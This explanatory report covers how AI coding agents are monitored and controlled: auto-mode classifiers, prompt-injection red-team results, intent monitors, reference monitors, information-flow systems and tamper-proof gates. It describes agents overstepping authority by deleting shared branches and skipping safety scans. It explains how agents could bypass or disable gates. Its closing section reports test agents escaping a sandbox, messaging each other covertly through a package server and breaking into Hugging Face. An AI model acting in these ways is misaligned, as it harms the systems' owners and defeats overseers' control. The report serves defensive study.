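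With this design, if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March. It has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether the agent is about to send code to a public or a private repository.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge what the script does. The instructions are deliberately conservative about authority. The user's prompt establishes what the agent may do, and anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

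In the "clean up old branches" case from Anthropic's log, auto mode would send the command that lists the branches on the shared server to the classifier, because it is a shell command. The fast filter should let it through because it changes nothing. The list would go back to the agent but not to the classifier.

The agent's next command deletes every branch that matches its pattern, so the fast filter should flag it. As instructed, the reasoning stage then checks the command against more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible losses and changes to shared resources. Next, it looks for an exception, such as the one for updating the branch the agent is working on, but none applies. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the deletion. The user didn't name the shared server or any particular branch, so the classifier blocks the command.

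The harness sends the agent the refusal and the reason for it, with an instruction to find a safer path. The agent could delete only local copies or ask the user what to do. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user for input. Anthropic uses this case to illustrate what auto mode should block, so it isn't evidence of how often auto mode succeeds.

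Auto mode also runs the classifier when an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent. The first agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, so anything in it looks authorised. The classifier can still compare the instruction with the user's original request at that point.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic published its first measurements of auto mode in March 2026. The table gives the error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

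| Test set | Cases | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed most of the false alarms, but it also let through about five of the 52 overeager actions that the fast filter had caught. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because the agent receives the refusal and tries another approach.

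The 17% figure is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic built the set and ran the test. It drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misread the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The lower miss rate on data theft fits this explanation, since users'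 requests rarely contain anything resembling consent to send secrets to a stranger.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Few people seem to do so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and describes a study of how well human reviewers do.

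A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

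This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but weaker evidence about how well they judge an agent's authority, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the reviewer mainly had to notice them. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study.

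Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

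### Tests by outside organisations

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode's classifier in response. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across the shared and unseen attacks together fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters most because it shows that Anthropic hadn't merely patched the examples it was given.

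Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection using 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

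The zero success rate is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks switched off. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who could practise against the current ones might do better. Simon Willison, an independent developer who has predicted a serious security disaster involving coding agents, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation.

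### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, reports a much less favourable result. The researchers tested auto mode in April on 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, which are typical tasks in DevOps (deploying and running software). They varied how precisely each request was worded, how many items it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

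Each request came with a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to change. For example, the list for "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" included only that user's job for that ticket, though the system also held jobs with similar names. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything outside the list. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
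|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, never checked | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check, which leaves a gap. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often opened the project file that listed the stored items and removed the entry by hand, and the classifier never evaluated the edit. The agents weren't trying to evade anything. They used the tool that was available. An organisation that keeps the settings for live systems in its project folders has the same gap.

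The choice of cases explains more of the difference from Anthropic's 17% than unchecked edits do, since the classifier still allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work and had seemed wrong to someone. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and counted every action that touched a forbidden one, however routine it looked. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable.

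The classifier also lacked information that the researchers used to label the actions. A branch's owner may be identified only in a tool result, which the harness removes. The classifier rarely flagged commands that deleted a single branch by its exact name, even though the branch might belong to someone else. It more often flagged commands that deleted several at once. Ji and colleagues infer that it treats a command's breadth as a sign of danger and doesn't check whether each item is the user's to delete.

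This helps explain why auto mode allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe actions in the branch tasks, even though Anthropic gives branch deletion as an example of what auto mode blocks. That example is a broad deletion on a shared server, which is easier to recognise.

The stress test was limited to one model, simulated systems and a single run of each request. Another language model labelled the actions, but it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 the researchers checked. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the 81.0% only to 79.6%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

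Of the two error rates, Anthropic's is probably the better guide for ordinary coding in one person's repository. An operator whose agents manage shared jobs and branches with similar names should expect a considerably higher miss rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When the permission is written down

Language models can judge well whether an action was authorised when they have the relevant evidence. In October 2026, Jing and colleagues gave eight automatic reviewers, not including auto mode, the policy, request and record of permissions for each case in their benchmark. Two reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. A third, Qwen3Guard, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it checks for harmful content, which an unauthorised refund doesn't contain.

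Another test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, whose own software supplied the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. Model choice matters, but the best results suggest that much of auto mode's trouble with ambiguous requests comes from missing evidence, because a reviewer can't look up a permission that the user never stated.

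The experiment also shows that a high block rate can be misleading. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for its findings in a structured format, and in one run none of the 80 forbidden operations went through. But 58 of them were blocked because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and only ten of the 80 lawful operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 lawful operations went through and still no forbidden ones.

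Requiring approval from a second reviewer, Safeguard, as well as Qwen3.5-27B prevented the one wrong approval that Qwen3.5-27B had made alone. But Safeguard also rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

Even explicit consent to a command is limited evidence that the user intended its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The users presumably didn't know about these effects, and the text of a command doesn't show what a compiled program will do.

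Consent is also only useful evidence if the person giving it can be trusted. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by instructing the agent to make particular tool calls. When the instruction was in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. This follows from treating the user's messages as the source of authority, which suits a developer working alone but is riskier for a company whose agent takes requests from customers or from employees with different levels of access.

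### The Intent Profile

A company can instead write down what it deployed the agent to do and judge everything against that. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this, the Intent Profile, in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. They work for Microsoft, which sells agents and security software.

The profile draws on three trusted sources. Organisational intent consists of company policy and legal obligations, role intent covers the responsibilities of the agent's job, and developer intent comes from the agent's instructions, tools and configuration. If they conflict, organisational intent takes precedence, followed by role intent and then developer intent. A lower source can fill in details but can't permit what a higher one forbids.

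The user's request is not a trusted source because it might be mistaken or malicious, so the monitor checks it against the agent's profile. For example, a request to analyse a prompt injection would be acceptable for an agent that investigates attacks, but outside the purpose of one that plans holidays.

A language model reads the three sources once for each agent and extracts the profile. The profile records the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its tools, which data it may use and what it must refuse or refer to someone else. Copty and colleagues define intent drift using a function *C*(*a*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t</sub>, *P*), which equals 1 if action *a*<sub>t</sub> is consistent with profile *P* in context *h*<sub>t</sub>, and 0 otherwise. An agent has drifted if *C* is 0 for at least one of its actions. An agent that refuses a malicious request hasn't drifted.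 No one can compute *C* exactly, so another language model estimates it.

The researchers first tested the profile on requests, before any agent acted on them. They generated 887 requests, in four classes, for 35 invented agents. A benign request fits the profile. An out-of-scope request doesn't fit but is innocent, an abusive one is a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, and a malicious one has an explicit aim such as stealing data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are correct) with recall.

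| What the classifier received besides the request and its context | Average F1 | F1 on out-of-scope requests | F1 on malicious requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 2% | 41% |
| The original policies and configuration | 45% | 8% | 50% |
| The Intent Profile | 79% | 76% | 72% |

The original policies contained the same information as the profile but barely helped, so the improvement came from reorganising that information. The effect is surprisingly large, and the benchmark may have favoured the profile because its invented agents were generated from a grid of purposes, workflows and capabilities, which resembles the profile's headings. Real company policies are also longer and messier than the short summaries in the test.

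A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers in which agents encounter planted instructions. The monitors had to identify which of about 10,500 completed sessions contained a successful attack. Copty and colleagues compared the profile with AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that checks an agent's actions against the user's request.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
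|---|---|---|---|
| Session record only | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |
| With agent's configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| With Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |

The profile had the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck would have been more useful at the score threshold of 0.5 used for the last two columns. The published figures imply that the profile-based monitor wrongly flagged about 9% of the sessions without a successful attack, and AlignmentCheck about 1%. The monitors use different scoring scales, and Copty and colleagues report that the profile does particularly well at strict thresholds, so it might be more useful than AlignmentCheck at a different threshold. An operator would have to choose the threshold using its own sessions. Only 97 of the test sessions had no attack, which is too few to estimate how often the monitor would interrupt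 normal work.

The researchers also used the profile to rewrite requests and other incoming text before the agent received them, removing whatever didn't fit. In simulated responses, the agent behaved correctly 85% of the time, compared with 78% for DataFilter, an existing filter, and 69% with no protection. Rewriting also lowered the share of benign requests the agent fulfilled, from 97% without protection to 91%.

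A profile could prevent a user from talking an agent into something its operator has forbidden, while auto mode's reading of consent may not. A profile would help less with a request like "clean up old branches", because it describes the agent's general purpose, and what the user has authorised can change with every request. Managing branches is part of a coding agent's job, so deleting them from the shared server would fit the profile unless company policy specifically protected that server.

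## How does consequence-based control work?

Under consequence-based control, the operator decides in advance which effects an agent may have. Software then allows, holds or blocks each action according to its effect, whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Auto mode and the Intent Profile instead rely on a judgement about purpose or permission, which can go wrong when a request is ambiguous.

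Suppose an operator has a rule that no agent may delete anything from the shared server until a person approves. In the "clean up old branches" case, the deletion would wait for approval whether the agent was overeager, had made a mistake or was following an attacker's instructions. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and it also delays deletions the user wanted.

### The reference monitor

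The idea dates from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did little to stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run programs. An agent with working credentials poses much the same problem.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted kinds of access. The list works like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write".

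Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet these requirements, because much of it ran with the memory checks suspended and, with its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

Anderson's requirements also apply to controls on agents. A short program that compares a payment with a limit can easily meet the size requirement, but a check that depends on a large language model, such as auto mode's classifier, can't, because nobody can completely analyse a model's weights.

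### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing that follows can undo it. The monitor can stop a program before its next step. It has information about that step and the ones already taken, but not about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

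More formally, let σ be one run of a program and σ[..i] its first *i* steps. If σ violates a safety property, then for some *i*, every possible run that begins with σ[..i] also violates it.

The rule "Never send this file outside the company" is a safety property. If an agent sends the file at step 12, it violates the rule at that step regardless of what it does next, and a monitor could have blocked the step.

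"Act in good faith" is not a safety property. One purchasing agent might choose a supplier because it considers that supplier the best, while another takes exactly the same steps to benefit an attacker. A monitor that observes only the steps has to treat both agents alike.

A monitor also can't enforce a duty to finish something. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. The monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still stop and never deliver. Similarly, a monitor can prevent an agent from deleting a database before a backup exists, but it can't make the agent create the backup.

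Operators can often replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, a company could forbid a purchasing agent to pay any new supplier without a second approval, instead of asking it to act in good faith. This will delay some legitimate purchases.

Even an enforceable rule can fail if it misses some of the actions it should cover. Schneider describes a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which an automaton like those in Quarry can enforce with two states. But the operator has to identify every way to read a file and every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deep in the system. A coding agent could send data by email, web request or ticket comment, or by pushing code to a public repository.

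### Choosing effects, checkpoints and responses

An operator first has to choose which effects to govern. Sensible candidates are effects that are hard to reverse or reach people outside the organisation, such as deletions, payments and published code.

The operator then chooses where to check for harmful consequences. To protect shared branches, for example, a check on the agent's commands would have to recognise every command and script that can delete a branch. These all end in a request to the repository server, so a check on the server needs to recognise only that request. However, the server usually has no information about which user or task the deletion was for.

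*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes separating the decision to allow an action from its enforcement. The system makes each decision once, using information about the user, the session and any agents in between. Existing controls on the network, accounts, devices and data then enforce the decision, and the action goes ahead only if every relevant control permits it. Tallam tested the software that makes the decisions, but not the complete architecture with a working agent.

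The operator also has to choose what happens when an action breaks a rule. Blocking is the simplest response, but Tallam lists six others:

- pause the agent
- escalate the decision to a person
- narrow the agent's permissions
- modify the action
- defer the action until some condition holds
- roll back an effect that has already happened

For example, a gate could delay a database update until a backup exists, or archive data that the agent tried to delete permanently. Rolling back an action works only if the operator has kept something to restore, and it can't undo a leak once an outsider has read the file.

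Holding actions for approval works only if people consider each one. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, so an operator who holds every action will probably get little protection. It makes more sense to hold only a few actions with serious effects and make as many others reversible as possible.

### Sandboxes, allowlists and limits

Some controls restrict an agent's effects without classifying its commands. For instance, an operator can run an agent in a sandbox for real work as well as for tests. The operating system lets the agent use only certain folders and connections. If the agent runs a destructive command, only the contents of the sandbox are at risk. But the agent needs real files and accounts to do useful work, and any that the operator puts in the sandbox are exposed.

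A network allowlist lists the destinations an agent may contact, and a server between the agent and the internet blocks requests to any others. In the earlier example of a customer file, an allowlist would block the upload to an unfamiliar server without anyone estimating the odds that the plan was harmful. It wouldn't stop an upload to an approved service, such as a code-sharing site, where the attacker also has an account.

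Short-lived permissions limit how long a mistake or a stolen key can do damage. An agent might receive a key that works for fifteen minutes in one repository. If another agent finds the key in a configuration file after that time, the key will no longer work.

Permissions can also shrink as agents delegate work to each other. In Tallam's design, an agent at the end of a chain has only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds:

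effective permissions = *C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *C*<sub>n</sub>

Here, *C*<sub>1</sub> is the set of permissions held by the person who started the task, and *C*<sub>n</sub> is the set held by the last agent. Expired permissions don't count. If a user can read and delete branches but gives an assistant permission only to read and create them, any agent the assistant calls can at most read them, even if its own account has more permissions.

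A spending limit has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. With only a limit of $500 per payment, an agent could make 100 payments of $499 and spend $49,900. A daily limit of $1,000 would block the third payment. Limits on totals also work for the records an agent deletes or the messages it sends.

With staged changes, the agent prepares a change but doesn't apply it. It might draft an email, propose a code edit or update a copy of a database. A reviewer can then check the result as well as the command. In the case from *Shall We Approve?* where a database update also deleted three tables, running the update on a copy first would have revealed the deletions. But staging slows work down, and some actions, such as phone calls, can't be staged.

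### Tracking where information came from

A rule against sending a particular file may not catch an agent that summarises the file and sends the summary. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and applying the same labels to anything derived from it.

*SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels record how sensitive data is, so that a salary list can't reach someone without permission to read it. Integrity labels record how much the operator trusts the data, so that text from a web page can't determine who receives a payment. Fides, a system covered in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), enforces both kinds while an agent runs.

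No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce an information-flow policy exactly, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. For example, if an agent replies "yes" when the company is planning layoffs and "no" when it isn't, the reply reveals the secret without containing any text from the plan. Practical systems therefore enforce stricter rules that also block some harmless flows.

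Language models make these rules especially restrictive. After a model reads a single untrusted web page, a cautious system has to treat all of the model's later output as untrusted. The agent might then be unable to send even a routine email.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces this problem by using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but can't use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, traces the two-model arrangement to a pattern Willison published in 2023.

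Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the notes. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the notes, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and emails the notes to it. An attacker who plants an instruction in the notes to delete the user's inbox can't add that step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the notes.

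The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL guards against this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before the program sends the email, a policy checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the notes and blocks the email if not.

Accounts differ on how much this protection reduces an agent's usefulness. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction in usefulness as comparatively modest.

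*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) suggests that the loss in completed tasks is larger for at least some work. It compares CaMeL with a new system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. When both systems enforced their policies, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, so CaMeL completed at most about half of the tasks. Without the policies, ELBA's lead was about 15%, which suggests that most of CaMeL's difficulty came from the policy checks rather than from splitting the work between two models. ELBA lets the model that handles outside material use tools, but restricts those tools after the model reads something untrusted. ELBA's developers made the comparison, and it covers one group of tasks.

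CaMeL's protection also depends on the people who write its policies. *SPA* points out that each tool needs its own policy and that the guarantees fail if a policy is wrong or incomplete. Existing information-flow methods also add substantial delay, which limits their use in agents that must respond quickly, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

Connecting several agents can create a new gap in CaMeL's protection. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a database agent and a coordinating agent both receive a planted instruction as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. The coordinating agent then passes it to an email agent, whose privileged model treats the message as its task, follows the planted instruction and sends private information to the attacker.

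CaMeL also does little about overeager behaviour, because it trusts the user's request and whatever plan the privileged model makes from it. If that model interprets "clean up old branches" as permission to delete shared ones, no untrusted data is involved, so only a policy on deletion would stop it.

### A gate that classifies commands

Taneja and Weber, whose classifier compared skill documents with the commands an agent ran, also developed a gate that controls effects more directly. It runs before each tool call and assigns the command to one of 33 consequence classes, such as reading credentials, running code from the internet or changing a test file. If a command matches several classes, the gate uses the most severe one. A command that matches none goes into the generic class.

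The gate doesn't use a language model, so the same version always classifies the same command the same way. It doesn't read the skill's documentation either, so an attacker can't influence it by describing a dangerous installation in reassuring terms. It looks for dangerous words only where they would have an effect, although it once flagged a command as destructive because of text the command was writing to a file.

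The median delay was 67.6 milliseconds per call, nearly all of it from starting the gate's process and passing data to it. Keeping records may be a bigger problem under heavy use. Each check added about 12 kilobytes to the gate's store, and the gate slowed from about 67 checks per second to under 20 over the first 15,000 checks.

Taneja and Weber first used the gate to examine 29,257 skills on ClawHub that all three scanners and the final review had rated clean. It found 705 whose documentation contains instructions for an action that many operators forbid agents to take unsupervised. In 658 of them, the instructions were to download and run code. One publisher, oomol, accounted for 506 of the 705 because it repeated the same installation command across its products. The remaining 199 came from 134 other publishers.

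The researchers checked 100 of the 705 by hand and judged 92 to be correct detections. None of the 92 showed signs of malicious intent, so the scanners were not necessarily wrong. A company's ordinary installer can be harmless and still break a bank's rule against running unreviewed code. Taneja and Weber cite two security standards, not a survey of operators, to support their claim that many operators would forbid these actions.

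They then tested the gate with a live agent, using skills that had passed every scan but documented an action that the gate never allows without approval. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, had up to four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. It attempted such an action with 23 of the 53 skills for which it issued any command, and the gate stopped the action each time before it ran. In 22 of the 23 cases, the agent was trying to run code from the internet.

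The perfect result depends on the gate's own classifications, which the researchers used to count the attempts. If the gate had mistaken a dangerous command for an ordinary one, the command would not have been among the 23. In a separate test of commands rewritten without changing their effect, the gate recognised an average of 52% across the rewriting techniques. The live test is good evidence that agents often attempt these actions while following skills that scanners have cleared, but weaker evidence that the gate catches them all.

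The gate also interrupted harmless work. It held or blocked 170 commands in the live test, or 3.2 per skill, and 145 of these were in the generic class. If the operator had let generic commands run without approval, the rate would have fallen to 0.5 per skill. But that setting would also let dangerous commands run when the gate fails to recognise them, because they fall into the generic class too.

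### How many clean runs justify trust

Operators will want to let agents act without approval once similar actions have gone well many times. Taneja and Weber's gate keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and consequence class, so an agent could become free to edit documentation in a repository while still needing approval to edit code there. Actions in 13 of the 33 classes always need approval, including reading credentials and running code from the internet.

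The number of successes needed follows from the same calculation as the 59 harmless cases for a probe's threshold. If each attempt independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of *N* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To exclude that failure rate at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

*N* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

After ten clean runs, the operator can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%, because an action that fails that often has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The chance that the next attempt fails is lower, about 8.3% if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a reliable agent from one that fails a quarter of the time, but Taneja and Weber's own product nevertheless uses ten as its default.

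The number of approvals can be much larger than *N*, because a single rejection resets the count to zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the expected number of approvals is (1 − *q*<sup>*N*</sup>) / ((1 − *q*)*q*<sup>*N*</sup>), where *q* = 1 − *p*.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Expected approvals if that is the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
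| 1% | 299 | about 1,920 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

These thresholds apply to each action, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a long run of actions without failures. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

The calculation also makes assumptions that favour the agent. Repeated actions on one resource tend to resemble each other, so 59 of them provide less evidence than 59 independent trials. A more serious problem, according to Taneja and Weber, is that the record covers only actions under human review. If the reviewer has been catching bad actions, the agent may do worse once the review stops. And if the reviewer has been approving everything without reading it, some runs counted as clean may have included bad actions.

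A clean record can't rule out a future attack. An agent that has edited documentation safely 59 times may still follow a malicious instruction the first time it encounters one. For actions with severe consequences, it seems wiser to keep requiring approval or make the effect reversible than to rely on the agent's record.

### Effects that build up over several commands

A check on individual commands can miss an effect that only a combination of commands produces. For example, Taneja and Weber's gate misses a download followed by a separate command that runs the file. In their earlier experiment, an agent whose direct installation had failed downloaded the script separately and then read it. The agent had no reason to evade the gate, but if it had run the saved script, the gate would have missed the danger.

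History-aware checks address this by keeping state between commands. A gate could record that a file came from the internet and block any later attempt to run it. It would have to keep tracking the file if the agent copied or renamed it. Such a check fits within Schneider's result because the violation still happens at a definite step. Basin (2012) likewise counts history-based access control among the policies a monitor can enforce.

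Another kind of history-aware check counts repeated actions. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested one on 500 financial requests that were each acceptable alone. A version without memory approved all 500, while the history-aware version approved only two automatically. It began escalating requests after three actions and refusing them after eleven.

This shows why memory matters, but not how well the protocol identifies harm. A check without memory gives the same answer to the same request every time. However, a legitimate batch of 500 payments could trigger the same refusals as a fraudulent one. In an early version, frequent harmless activity in one area also raised an agent's risk score in another, and Fernandez fixed this by counting each context separately. Someone who knew the scoring formula could still keep every request below the threshold. Fernandez designed both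 the protocol and the tests.

A history-aware check can also make sure that an agent doesn't skip a safety step when something goes wrong. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent may switch to another upload tool and skip the scan. When the researchers made such safety steps fail, agents acted without the required protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, even though no attacker had told them to.

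The ARGUS system keeps a list of required protections separate from the agent's plan. It links the evidence for each protection to the current version of the resource, so a scan no longer counts if the file changes afterwards. It tests a new plan in isolation and checks the protections again immediately before an upload or other effect.

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues recorded 97 violations in 288 runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. If those 576 runs were independent, the true violation rate could still be about 0.5%, by the same formula as for clean runs. ARGUS can also help agents find a safe alternative. When services failed, one model's rate of safe task completion was 22.2 percentage points higher with this help than with blocking alone, although the benefit varied between models. The researchers built the test environment themselves, and an operator would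 still have to specify which protections each task needs.

### Permitted actions, persuasion and gates within reach

An agent can also do harm through an action that the policy allows. If an attacker tricks an invoice agent into approving a false invoice, a gate that permits invoice approvals will let it through. A more detailed policy can help, for instance by requiring a matching purchase order or a second approval for a new bank account. But a false invoice that matches a real order and falls within the spending limit would still pass, and tightening the rules further would delay more legitimate payments.

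Some harm never involves an action that the gate can check. An agent might persuade an employee to transfer money, or give a customer biased financial advice, just by writing a reply. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their gate misses such harm, and suggest using scanners that read a skill's instructions for signs of it. An operator could also make the gate check replies, but it would have to interpret their meaning to detect manipulation, so it would probably need a language model and no longer be predictable. If the employee then transfers the money through a company system, a rule on payments might still stop the transfer.

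A gate is also vulnerable if the agent can reach it. Taneja and Weber's gate runs on the same machine as the agent, which could disable the gate by editing the configuration file that activates it, or bypass it by using a tool it doesn't cover. The gate signs its records so that an operator can detect later changes to them, but the signatures don't prevent the agent from switching the gate off. The design therefore falls short of Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamperproof.

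One solution is to make the system that carries out an action require proof that a gate approved it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a design in which the gate issues a signed approval for one specific action, and the executing system refuses any action without a valid approval. An agent that bypasses the gate then has no approval to present. If the gate fails, actions wait or are refused, which is safer than letting them through but can halt legitimate work.

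Fatmi, who works for the company that develops Faramesh, reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. However, Fatmi also reports that the approval check covered 99.93% of attempts in normal operation, so by the definition given, about seven in every 10,000 ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but an approval check should stop those too.

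The design also depends on where the operator keeps the signing key and runs the executing system. If both are on a machine the agent controls, the agent could sign its own approvals. An operator can prevent this by keeping them on a separate server and giving the agent no other credentials for the protected resource. Then, even if the agent disabled everything on its own machine, it could not make a payment or delete a shared branch without approval.

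## How were the agent incidents of 2026 detected?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two days, from unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning but took nine days to connect the agents to the attack.

Most of what is known comes from three accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone had worked out whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research study the agents' records.

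The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all reach a server that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

The table covers these events and one earlier case at OpenAI. "Not stated" means that the company's account doesn't say.

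| Incident | First signal | Who noticed | Delay | Evidence for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet, May | Not stated | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks after the first message | Files on the package server, agents' reasoning |
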